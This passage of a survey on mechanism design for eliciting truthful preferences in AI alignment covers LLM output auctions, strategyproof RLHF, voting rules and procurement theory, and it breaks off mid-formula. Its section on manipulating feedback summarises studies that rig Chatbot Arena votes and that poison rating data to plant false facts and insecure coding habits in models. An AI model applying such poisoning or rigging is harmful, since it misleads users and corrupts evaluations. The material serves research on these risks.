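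Real groups might also be unable to write down a reward model. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for such groups, in which participants only say which of two options they prefer. A planner estimates each participant's costs from the answers and applies VCG to the estimates. Quadrupling the number of questions roughly halves the most that anyone can gain by lying. The number of questions needed depends on how many features describe an option, not on how many options there are. With ten features, the guarantee requires more than 55 questions per person. It also requires that costs be a weighted sum of those features and that the planner know how erratically people answer. Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market in which consumers shift their use of appliances.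 Nobody seems to have tried it on a language model yet.

### Auctions for a single reply

Training several models may be affordable for a system that hospitals will use for years, but not for each question a user asks. Most work on payments for language model outputs concerns advertisers who want to influence individual replies. The same methods could in principle serve any group whose members disagree about what a model should write and are willing to pay.

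*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the first such auction. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it computes. In the token auction, each advertiser has its own language model, which the auctioneer can consult, and reports only a bid. The auctioneer averages the models' probabilities for the next token, giving more weight to the models of higher bidders, and draws the token from the averaged probabilities.

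Suppose an airline's model gives the word "fly" a probability of 0.8, a resort's model gives it 0.2, and both give the remaining probability to "stay". If each bids 1, the bid-weighted average for "fly" is 0.5. The auctioneer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "fly" if the number is 0.5 or less, and "stay" otherwise. If the number is 0.4, the airline's bid changed the word from "stay" to "fly", because without it the probability of "fly" would have been 0.2. The airline then pays 0.5, the lowest bid that would have raised the probability to 0.4. If the number is 0.1 or 0.6, the airline's bid didn't change the word, so it pays nothing.

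Dütting and colleagues prove that such a charge exists whenever a higher bid always moves the probabilities towards those of the bidder's own model. Weighted averaging has this property, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, another natural method, does not. In a demonstration with a modified version of Google's Bard, as Beta Resort's share of the bids grew, the text changed smoothly from an advertisement for the fictitious Alpha Airlines, through joint advertisements, to one for the resort. With two competing hotels, the model sometimes mixed up the names and promoted a "Gamma Resort" that did not exist.

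The auction relies on the assumption that advertisers don't misrepresent their models. Dütting and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that nobody could predict the effect of misrepresentation. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, reject the assumption and find the auction easy to manipulate without it. They add that an airline may pay for every word of "for the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the next token, where its name would have appeared.

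Their alternative, MOSAIC, sells influence over whole replies. A model writes a set of candidate replies, such as 20, and each advertiser reports how much each candidate is worth to it. A lottery then picks one, giving candidate *j* the weight *w*ⱼ exp(*R*ⱼ/τ), where *R*ⱼ is its total reported value and *w*ⱼ is higher for replies that the original model would be likely to give. The platform chooses τ, and a higher τ keeps the replies closer to those of the original model.

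Ordinary VCG would not work here because it is truthful only if the designer finds the best option, and nobody can search every possible reply. If the search misses the best one, an advertiser may be able to get a better result by lying. MOSAIC avoids this problem by defining the total as *W* = τ log Σ *w*ⱼ exp(*R*ⱼ/τ), a smoothed version of the highest total on the list, which a computer can calculate exactly. On average, the payments leave each advertiser with the difference between *W* with its report and *W* without it, just as VCG does with the ordinary total. Reporting truthfully is therefore each advertiser's best strategy however short the list is. As the list grows, the lottery approaches the ideal balance between the advertisers' values and closeness to the original model.

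In the hospital example, suppose there are two candidate replies, one cautious and one fast, with equal *w*ⱼ, and τ is 20. The fast reply then appears 62% of the time. The 38% chance of the cautious reply is worth 22.7 to A, which pays 13.8 on average, for a net gain of 8.9. If A claims 80, the chance of the cautious reply rises to 62%, but A's average payment rises to 30.9 and its net gain falls to 6.4.

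Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 invented questions, each with two invented advertisers. When the model generated candidate replies without information about the advertisers, it almost never mentioned them, and even 20 candidates brought them no benefit. When it received a short description of each advertiser, 20 candidates came close to the ideal and took about as much computation as five ordinary replies. However, the truthfulness proof takes the list of candidates as given. Since the descriptions influence which candidates are on the list, someone has to check that the descriptions are accurate.

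MOSAIC cannot guarantee that every advertiser will be better off for taking part. An unfavourable reply may harm an advertiser whether or not it joins, much as A had to live with the fast setting. The user does not bid, so closeness to the original model stands in for the user's interests, and the platform decides how much weight that closeness gets.

*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to individual tokens, proposing an auction in which advertisers report at each step how valuable every possible continuation would be. The platform accepts a new report only if it agrees with the value the advertiser gave before, so advertisers cannot wait for a favourable opening and then exaggerate. In simulations with three advertisers per topic, this auction produced a total value of 0.52 and revenue of 0.83 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.44 and 0.53 for MOSAIC. A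 much simpler method came close, with 0.51 and 0.75, by writing a separate reply for each advertiser and then holding a second-price auction (the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid).

No advertiser could calculate a value for every possible next word, so Liu and colleagues have the platform do it with a model it trains on advertising results. The theorem then protects the platform from dishonest advertisers, but the advertisers no longer write their own reports. They have to trust the platform, which also collects the payments, to estimate what they want.

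Zhao, Hu and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) abandoned the truthful payment in *LLM-Auction* because it took too much computation. They train the model to take bids into account as it writes, and charge advertisers in proportion to their bids. Advertisers who want the largest profit then bid less than their true value. Those who want as much exposure as possible at a fixed rate of return still do best to bid honestly, but the value they report is their true value divided by that rate.

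VCG itself remains practical when a computer can find the best option in a fixed set. *Inference Auctions* (2026) uses it to set the order in which a provider handles users' requests to a language model, and gives a fast way to compute every user's charge without rescheduling all the requests for each user.

### What companies use

Auctions over the content of replies remain largely theoretical. *PILA* (2026), a paper on inserting advertisements into replies, concludes that the existing auction designs cannot be used in practice.

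In the largest test so far of advertising in a chatbot, OpenAI sells space next to the answers but deliberately offers no open way to buy influence over them. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisements do not change the system's answers. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that the company auctions sponsored placements. The software that selects advertisements runs separately from the software that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). By the end of August 2026, the programme was earning $1 billion a year on an annualised basis.

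Even what advertisers report is moving away from the VCG model. *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* (Southern, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's advertising system is replacing the maximum bid with a target for average cost. A maximum bid is close to what bidders report under VCG, which is the most that something is worth to them. The platform learns much less about that value from an average target.

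Payments are even harder to arrange for the people whose comparisons train a model. They are usually paid by developers, and few would pay for a say in how the model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes financial incentives as often impractical and proposes a training method that resists strategic answers without using payments.

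## Eliciting preferences without payments

When the people whose comparisons train a model disagree, fitting a single reward model to their answers combines conflicting preferences into one, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out. An election does the same, and a theorem from the 1970s limits how far any election can discourage dishonest votes.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

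A voting rule takes every voter's ranking of the options and picks one winner. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently in 1975, that no voting rule has all four of these properties:

- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- The rule is strategyproof.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

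With only two options, majority voting has the other three properties, but voters can have a reason to lie when there is a third option. Suppose the three hospitals rank a cautious, a medium and a fast setting as follows.

| Hospital | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cautious | Medium | Fast |
| B | Medium | Fast | Cautious |
| C | Fast | Cautious | Medium |

Two of the three prefer cautious to medium, two prefer medium to fast, and two prefer fast to cautious. If the rule picks cautious, B gets its last choice. But if B claims that fast is its favourite, fast beats each of the others by two votes to one. Any rule that always elects an option that beats each of the others must then pick fast, which B prefers to cautious. Similarly, if the rule picks medium, C can gain by putting cautious first, and if it picks fast, A can gain by putting medium first.

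The theorem also covers rules that ignore majorities, and looking at which winners each hospital can bring about helps to explain why. With the other hospitals' reports fixed, there is a list of winners that B could bring about by changing its own report. Under a strategyproof rule, the actual winner must be B's favourite on that list, or B would lie to get something better. The same winner must also be A's favourite on A's list and C's favourite on C's list. If voters can hold any ranking of three or more options, these conditions are guaranteed to hold together only when one voter's list contains every possible winner and everyone else's contains just one. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) call these lists menus and use them to describe strategyproof ways of training an AI system.

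Letting a voting rule use chance helps only a little. Gibbard proved in 1977 that a rule that must elect any option everyone ranks first is strategyproof only if it draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite.

A designer who cannot charge people for influence has three main options. One is to apply the rule only to questions on which people's preferences take a simpler form. Another is to accept a rule under which people can gain only a little by lying. The third is to deal with the same people repeatedly and make their future influence depend on their past reports.

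### Median rules

Suppose the hospitals' ideal levels of caution are 2 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 4. If C reports 10 instead of 6, the average rises to 5.33, much closer to what C wants. The median (the middle report) stays at 4.

C cannot gain by misreporting under the median rule. Any report above 4 leaves the median at 4, and a report below 4 moves it away from C's ideal. Given the other two reports, C's menu, meaning the settings it can bring about, runs from 2 to 4, A's from 4 to 6, and B's from 2 to 6. Each actor's favourite setting on its own menu is 4.

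This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning each hospital has one ideal setting and likes a setting less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. The decline can be steeper on one side than the other. C's ranking in the table above is not single-peaked, because C prefers both extremes to the middle. A hospital might have such a preference if it could hire staff for a cautious system or save money with a fast one, but found a medium system both expensive and unsafe.

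The result goes back to a 1980 paper by the economist Hervé Moulin. It also holds for groups, since no set of hospitals can all benefit by lying together. Under VCG, by contrast, B and C could get the fast setting for free by exaggerating together. A designer can also shift the median by adding fixed votes in advance. With two extra votes of 10, for example, the most cautious hospital always gets the setting it prefers, and honesty is still the best strategy for all three.

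The median's drawback is that it ignores how far the other hospitals are from the middle. If C's true ideal were 10, the median would still be 4. If harm grows with the square of the distance, the total harm would be 40, compared with about 35 at the average of 5.33. The designer accepts the greater harm because it cannot tell whether C's ideal is really 10 or C is exaggerating from 6.

The guarantee weakens when the hospitals choose several settings at once. Taking the median of each setting separately is still strategyproof if each hospital's preference on one setting does not depend on the others. But suppose C wants a caution level of 6 only if the system also transfers patients freely, because otherwise it would have nowhere to put the extra admissions. If A and B both vote for few transfers, C cannot change that result and now prefers as little caution as possible. C then does better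 by reporting 2, which gives a caution level of 2, than by honestly reporting 6, which gives 4.

Settings can also be linked because some combinations are impossible. Suppose the hospitals have 10 hours of staff time to divide among three tasks. A wants to spend five hours each on the first and second, B on the first and third, and C on the second and third. The median for each task is five hours, so the three medians add up to 15 hours, more than the 10 available.

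### How one labeler can mislead a model

A language model's replies have many features, and the labelers who judge them usually report their preferences only by comparing pairs of replies. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, examines how much of the median's guarantee still holds under these conditions.

In their model, there are *k* labelers, and each reply has a score on each of *d* features. Labeler *i* has a private list of weights θᵢ, one per feature, and values a reply at the weighted sum of its scores. Each labeler compares *n* pairs of replies and chooses the first of a pair with probability

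1 / (1 + exp(−(value of first − value of second))).

A dishonest labeler answers as if she had different weights. She wants the trained model to give replies she values highly, while the designer wants replies with the highest average value across all labelers.

Even with only two labelers, one can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose A cares only about catching critical cases and B only about avoiding false alarms, each with a weight of 1. One version of the system scores 0.5 on both features. Another scores 0.75 on catching cases and 0 on avoiding false alarms. If both labelers answer honestly, the first version wins by 1 to 0.75. If A instead answers as if avoiding false alarms were bad, with a weight of −1, the first version's total falls to 0.5 and the second wins. A's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

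A single labeler can do far more damage than this. In an example with eleven labelers, ten give accuracy a weight of 1 and the eleventh cares only about politeness. One reply scores almost 1 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. The other scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on politeness and almost 1 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. The accurate reply should win by almost 10 to 0.01. But if the eleventh labeler answers as if bullet points had a weight of 10, the most the method allows in this example, the other reply narrowly wins. She gains 0.01, while the other ten each lose almost 1.

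She can claim such a large weight because the method treats consistent choices as strong preferences. When two replies differ by one point, someone with a weight of 1 chooses the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, while someone with a weight of 10 almost always does. Scaling every labeler's weights to the same overall size would prevent this takeover, but A's lie in the previous example would still succeed.

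Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. The proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt, where each option is a reply with its own feature. The labelers' weights can then express any ranking of the replies, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies, and the method must either always follow one labeler's ranking or choose between only two replies.

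Suppose the method always picks hospital A's favourite reply. A values one reply at 1 and another at 0.99, while hospitals B and C value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The method picks the first, for a total value of 1, although the second would give 2.99. Drawing a hospital at random and picking its favourite can also give a low total. If each hospital has a favourite that the other two value at 0, and all three value the same compromise at 0.99, every draw gives a total of 1, although the compromise would give 2.97.

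### The pessimistic median

To do better than 1/*k*, the paper adds an assumption about which policies are possible (a policy is a rule for how the model responds) and accepts approximate truthfulness. Its algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeler's answers.)

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from her comparisons.
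2. Draw a region around each estimate that is very likely to contain her reported weights. The region shrinks as she makes more comparisons.
3. Pick one point from each region and take the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice of points to get a set of possible medians.
4. Calculate the value of each policy under whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.
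5. Choose the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.

The added assumption is that the average feature scores a policy can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box in *d* dimensions, so the designer can set each feature anywhere in its range without restricting the others. The best policy then sets every feature with a positive weight to the top of its range and every feature with a negative weight to the bottom. If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, only the sign of each feature's median weight would matter. With an odd number of labelers, the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature, so exaggeration would achieve nothing and honesty would be optimal.

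In practice the algorithm has to estimate the weights, and an error can change the sign of a median. This leaves some room for profitable lies. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler *i* can gain at most a constant times

κᵢ √((*d* + log(*k*/δ)) / *n*).

The coverage term κᵢ is large if person i's comparisons provide little information about some of the policies that could result. Standard guarantees for RLHF require good data only about the best policy, but this guarantee requires good data about every policy that could result, because a lie might lead to any of them.

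If everyone is honest, the welfare lost compared with the best policy is at most a constant times

√(*d* log(*k*/δ) / *k*) + *k* √((*d* + log(*k*/δ)) / *n*) × *C*,

where *C* measures how well the labelers' data cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from estimation error. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. Leaving the logarithms aside, a designer who doubles the number of labelers needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term constant, or eight times as many in total.

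The first term also requires the median weight to approach the average as the number of labelers grows. The proof derives this from the assumption that extreme weights are rare, but the median and average can still differ if preferences are skewed. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4. The average is +1, but with enough labelers the median is almost certain to be −1. The algorithm will then minimise a feature that would raise total welfare, however much data it has.

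The box assumption is a more serious limitation in practice. The hospitals' designer, for example, cannot set missed cases and false alarms independently. The hospitals can solve this easily by voting on the level of caution itself and taking the median, but a developer whose model has dozens of linked features has no single scale to vote on.

### Voting on one pair of replies at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box assumption by dividing the decision into the many questions the deployed system faces, each with two possible replies. People again value replies by a weighted sum of features. The designer uses each person's reported weights to work out how that person would vote on each question, then settles every question by a vote in which extra support never hurts a reply. Every such rule is strategyproof because each question has only two options and the result on one question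 does not change what anyone wants on another.

One rule of this kind answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. The paper proves that ordinary RLHF approaches it if labelers always choose the reply they prefer, each labeler answers the same share of every question, and the training questions resemble those the model will face. If 60% of labelers prefer the cautious reply, such a model gives it about 60% of the time. (The match is exact only for the average effect over all questions.)

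The guarantee of Wojtowicz and colleagues seems to conflict with *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey that describes labelers as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. The survey cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF behaves like a Borda count, which scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot and lets voters help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. The two results differ in how the developer uses the fitted scores. The guarantee applies to a model that picks replies at random in proportions set by those scores, so a developer who trains the model to always give the highest-scoring reply can't rely on it.

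If an AI system answers as a randomly chosen person would, a minority can also lose a great deal. When a few people feel strongly about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, the majority usually gets its way, and there is no limit to the share of welfare that can be lost. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model replies, where this rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who judged language model replies would have been better off if the model had chosen between replies by tossing a coin.

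### Reweighting labelers by past accuracy

A designer who deals with the same labelers every week can also use their record. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a rule that gives more influence to labelers whose earlier reports proved accurate. For each pair of replies, a labeler states the probability that the first is better. The system combines these probabilities using the labelers' current weights, updates the model and deploys it. Users' experience then shows which reply was really better, and the system multiplies each labeler's weight by

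1 − α × (average squared error of her stated probabilities),

where α sets how fast the weights change.

Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, 0.28 if she reports 0.8 and 0.40 if she reports 1. She therefore keeps the most weight by reporting what she believes. Squared error is a scoring rule, a formula under which stating one's true belief gives the best score on average.

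*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) uses a cruder formula to show that the exact rule for weighting labelers matters. In its example, a labeler gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If she believes the outcome has a 0.6 probability of being 1, she expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting honestly and 0.6 for reporting 0.8. Even a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with the squared error gives some labelers a reason to exaggerate.

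Hao and Duan also prove that, over time, the system becomes nearly as accurate as its best labeler. With *N* labelers and *T* rounds, its average squared error exceeds that labeler's by at most 3√(ln *N* / 2*T*). This guarantee is only useful after many rounds. After a year of weekly rounds with five labelers, the limit on this excess is 0.37, while a system that always answered 0.5 would have a total error of only 0.25. The system did better in simulations than the limit suggests. With five workers, the most accurate one's share of the total weight rose from 20% to over 90% within 500 rounds.

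One of the method's two strong assumptions is that labelers want influence for its own sake. A hospital that wants a particular level of caution might instead give up some future weight to get that level now. Labelers' goals also affect how they report under a median rule. In the 2024 paper, they want the system to select their own report, so they do best to copy one another.

The other assumption is that the truth eventually becomes known. The 2026 paper applies the method to tasks that meet this assumption, such as reporting traffic jams that road sensors later confirm. If the check is wrong with probability ε, a labeler's best report differs from her true belief by at most ε. But Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. The hospitals could use the method for questions such as whether a patient had sepsis, but no later event can show that A was wrong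 to want a caution level of 2. If the designer treated the majority's satisfaction as the truth, the method would reward hospitals for predicting the majority, and A would lose influence for having unusual preferences.

### Evidence that people can manipulate feedback

The most detailed evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. Users see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. A high rank is valuable publicity, so some voters have a motive to cheat.

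*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's replies with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation based on past votes, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 dishonest votes, although the model already had about 20,000 votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. Since the chosen model appears in few comparisons, the attacker would have had to start about 45,000 conversations to cast the first set of votes and 206,000 to cast the second. Limits on use and checks for automated accounts make an attack of this size much harder.

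*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs fewer dishonest votes. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so votes on other models can change the chosen model's rank. In simulations that started from about 1.7 million real votes, hundreds of dishonest votes were enough to raise a model's rank.

Neither team manipulated the live rankings, and the site's operators said in the first paper that they knew of no real attempts to do so. The studies therefore show only that manipulation was feasible.

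Ratings can also change a model itself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated replies, 10% of them malicious. When the attacker could write the malicious examples directly into the training data, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They treat these figures as an upper limit. They also report that a user who could only send prompts and rate the replies planted false facts and insecure programming habits with a few hundred interactions.

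A large provider collects far more ratings than this, so one user's share would be much smaller than 10%. That may offer less protection than it seems to, because Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. Estimating each person's preferences separately, as the pessimistic median does, might protect better. Hundreds of ratings from one user would then count as only one person's preferences, as long as that user could not open hundreds of accounts.

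### Do paid labelers have a reason to lie?

Strategic voting may be a minor problem for RLHF because developers pay most labelers to follow instructions. A labeler who compares replies for an hourly wage may never use the finished model. She probably doesn't know how the developer combines her answers with other labelers' answers, and she has little influence if there are thousands of them. The greater risk may be that she answers carelessly, so developers need ways to reward honest effort.

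This reply is convincing for much of the paid work, but pay can also give people a reason to lie about who they are. Hao and Duan (2026) cite studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lied about their background or experience to get better-paid work. A developer who wants feedback from nurses may therefore get it from people who only claim to be nurses, even if those people judge every response sincerely.

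Not all labelers work for pay, either. Hillel and colleagues point out that providers also train on ratings from ordinary users, some of whom care a great deal about what the model tells other people. The reply is weakest where a developer deliberately gives control to the people a system affects. Each of the three hospitals, for example, is affected by the result and knows it has one of only three votes.

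## Eliciting costs and capacities from producers

The hospitals' triage system also needs information on what each hospital can do and at what cost. If opening another bed costs hospital B $100 and the others would pay $400 for it, B has a reason to claim that it costs $400. B's accounts of what it spent may expose the lie, but they arrive months later and don't show what B could have managed with more effort.

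### The information rent

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out how a regulator should treat a monopoly when only the firm knows its costs. The regulator sets the firm's price and subsidy based on the cost it reports, and must do so without pushing the firm into a loss or giving it a reason to lie. Baron and Myerson consider giving the firm the whole social surplus, meaning what its output is worth to customers minus what it costs to produce. The firm would then choose the efficient price, but its customers would gain nothing.

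Suppose the hospital network wants to buy one extra bed from B for a winter night. The bed is worth $800 to the network, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. If the network offers $800, B accepts whenever the bed is worth more than it costs, but the network gains nothing. The network's best offer is $400, which B accepts 40% of the time. The network gains $400 when B accepts, so its average gain is $160.

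If B's cost is $100, B makes a profit of $300. This profit is an information rent, which an actor keeps because the designer cannot tell that actor apart from a less efficient one. Offering to pay whatever cost B reports, up to $400, would not avoid the rent, because B would always report $400.

The rent leads the designer to turn down some beds that are worth more than they cost. Suppose costs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the designer raises its offer from *c* to *c* + *d*, where *d* is small. With probability *d*, a producer that would have refused now accepts, and the designer pays about *c*. With probability *c*, the producer would have accepted anyway and now gets *d* more. The expected extra expense is *cd* + *cd* = 2*cd*, for an extra chance *d* of getting the bed. The designer therefore treats a cost of *c* as 2*c*, and buys only if 2*c* is less than the bed is worth. In the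 example, it gives up every bed that would cost between $400 and $800, an average loss of $80 out of a possible $320.

A regulator that puts some value on the firm's profit gives up less. If it counts a dollar of profit as worth 50 cents, it treats *c* as 1.5*c*. Many regulators, however, cannot pay subsidies. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) gives conditions under which such a regulator does best by setting a simple price cap. In some cases the best policy drives the highest-cost firms out of the market.

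### The ratchet effect

A designer that buys every year can learn from what a producer did last year and raise the target if the producer performed well. Producers can foresee this, so they avoid performing too well, which is known as the ratchet effect.

Suppose C can take up to 10 diverted patients a night and starts with a target of 6. It earns $1,000 for each patient above the target and loses $1,000 for each one below. Each year's target is the number C took the year before. If C takes 10 in both of the first two years, it earns $4,000 a night in the first and nothing in the second. If it takes 6 and then 10, it earns the same total but avoids the cost of treating four more patients a night in the first year. Over ten years, the nightly bonuses and penalties add up to $1,000 times the final year's number minus the first target, so the extra patients C takes in the first nine years add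 nothing to its total.

Soviet planners commonly set a factory's target above its previous output. In the 1950s the economist Joseph Berliner used interviews with former Soviet managers to describe how they hid spare capacity, bargained for easy targets and took care not to exceed the plan by much. Such interviews are good evidence that managers held back, but they cannot measure how much output was lost.

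In the 1970s the planners tried a bonus formula that rewarded managers for announcing an ambitious target and then meeting it. In the hospital example, C might earn $1,000 for each patient in the target it announces, plus $500 for each patient above that target, minus $1,500 for each one below. If C can take 10 patients, announcing 10 earns it $10,000, while announcing 6 or 14 earns it $8,000. Within a single year, C therefore does best by announcing its true capacity. But if the planner uses the announcement to set harsher terms next year, C again has a reason to announce 6.

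An AI system could create a ratchet without anyone intending it. If the triage system re-estimates each hospital's capacity every month from the number of patients it treated, a hospital that copes well gets more work. The designer can prevent this by fixing the terms for several years and ignoring what it learns in the meantime. The producer then keeps a larger rent, and the designer has a growing reason to break its commitment to the terms and change them early.

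### Why buyers and sellers miss worthwhile trades

Suppose B and C want to trade a bed and the system only mediates. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no incentive-compatible mechanism with voluntary participation and a balanced budget can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens. The theorem applies when the ranges of the seller's possible costs and the buyer's possible values overlap, and any figure in either range can occur.

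The proof is easiest to follow when the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* both lie between 0 and 1.

1. Suppose the seller's cost falls by a small amount *d*. She could still report the old cost, and would then earn *d* more whenever she sold. To keep her honest, the mechanism must raise her expected profit by about *d* times her chance of selling.
2. If every worthwhile trade happens, her chance of selling is the chance that *v* exceeds *c*. A seller with a cost of 1 must expect a profit of at least 0, or she would not take part. Adding up the increases from there down to *c* gives the average gain that a trade with her creates. She must therefore expect to receive the whole gain.
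3. By the same argument, the buyer must also expect to receive the whole gain.
4. Each trade creates its gain only once, but the mechanism has to pay it out twice. Someone outside has to supply the difference.

Suppose a seller's cost *c* and a buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For trade to be efficient, the seller must expect a gain of (1 − *c*)²/2 and the buyer a gain of *v*²/2. Each of these averages 1/6, for a total of 1/3. The possible gains from trade average only 1/6, so efficient trade needs an average subsidy of 1/6.

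Without a subsidy, the rents have to come out of the gains. The seller's cost again counts as 2*c*, and by the same reasoning the buyer's value counts as 2*v* − 1. For the budget to balance, 2*v* − 1 must on average be at least 2*c* in the trades that take place, which means that *v* must exceed *c* by at least 1/2 on average. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average would be only 1/3. The cheapest way to raise it is to drop the trades with the smallest gains, and dropping those below 1/4 is just enough. Since a gain of size *g* has probability density 1 − *g*, the remaining trades are worth

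∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

or about 84% of the possible gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a broker who controls the only channel for trade and wants the largest profit.

| Rule | Trade happens when *v* exceeds *c* by | Share of possible gains | Average outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | Any amount | 100% | Subsidy of 1/6 |
| Best rule without a subsidy | At least 1/4 | 84% | None |
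| Most profitable rule for a broker | At least 1/2 | 50% | Broker earns 1/24 |

The share of the gains that is lost therefore depends on who owns the mediating AI system. Half would be lost if a company owned it and charged the hospitals as much as it could, compared with 16% if it were run for the hospitals' benefit.

A double auction that sets the price at the midpoint of the two offers can reach 84% without complicated software. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, where *c* is the seller's cost and *v* is the buyer's value, both as fractions of $1,000. If the bed costs C $400 and is worth $600 to B, C asks for $517 and B offers $483, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $200. If the bed is worth $700 to B, they trade at $533.

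The theorem has limits. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The losses also shrink as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because a single trader then has little influence on the price.

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, applies the result to AI agents that negotiate over buildings. When a landlord would pay for insulation and the tenant would get the lower heating bills, they have to bargain without knowing how much the insulation is worth to each other. Ghoroghi concludes that some popular policy goals cannot all be met at once, and treats public subsidy as part of the mechanism. The parties may also disagree about the probabilities of different energy prices over 25 years, and a mechanism that makes honesty the best choice under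 one set of probabilities may not do so under another.

### Controlling by price or by quantity

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a designer that does not know a producer's costs should order a quantity and when it should set a price.

Suppose each additional patient costs C $100 more than the one before, and the tenth costs $1,000 on average. On half of all nights every patient costs $200 more than average, and on the other half $200 less, but only C knows which kind of night it is. The system can order C to take 10 patients, or it can pay C $1,000 per patient. If it pays per patient, C takes 8 on expensive nights and 12 on cheap ones.

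If every diverted patient is worth $1,000 to A and B, however many C takes, then 8 and 12 are the right numbers, and the fixed order of 10 loses $200 a night compared with them. If instead A and B badly need to move about ten patients and gain little from moving more, so that each additional patient is worth $300 less than the one before, the right numbers are 9.5 and 10.5, on average over many such nights. The order then loses $50 a night, while the price loses $450.

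In general, the advantage of a price over an order is

σ²(*k* − *b*) / 2*k*²,

where σ² is the variance of the cost change, *k* is how fast the cost of another unit rises, and *b* is how fast its value falls. A price is better if *k* is greater than *b*, and an order is better if *b* is greater. Orders therefore suit cases in which a small shortfall is dangerous, such as oxygen supplies. They also gain an advantage when costs and needs rise together. In a flu epidemic, a fixed price would lead C to take fewer patients just when A and B needed it to take more.

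The system could do better than either by paying C exactly what each patient is worth to A and B. C would then choose the right number of patients every night, but would also collect the whole gain. This is Baron and Myerson's first option, with the largest possible information rent.

### A market among household devices

*Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial that changed the price of electricity every five minutes to keep demand within a power line's capacity, even though a capacity limit seems to call for controlling quantity directly. The trial, called the Olympic Peninsula Project, ran from early 2006 to March 2007 in Washington and Oregon.

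The team hoped for 200 homes but found only 112 that qualified. It divided them about evenly into a control group and three groups that paid either a fixed price, a time-of-use price that was higher at set hours, or a real-time price. Five municipal water pumps, an office building and several generators also took part. Because the equipment was in different places, the software treated it as if it were all on one line. The software also added some simulated generators.

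Residents on the real-time price did not have to name prices. They chose a temperature and a comfort setting, and the thermostat worked out a bid from

average price + (current temperature − desired temperature) × *k*σ / (limit − desired temperature),

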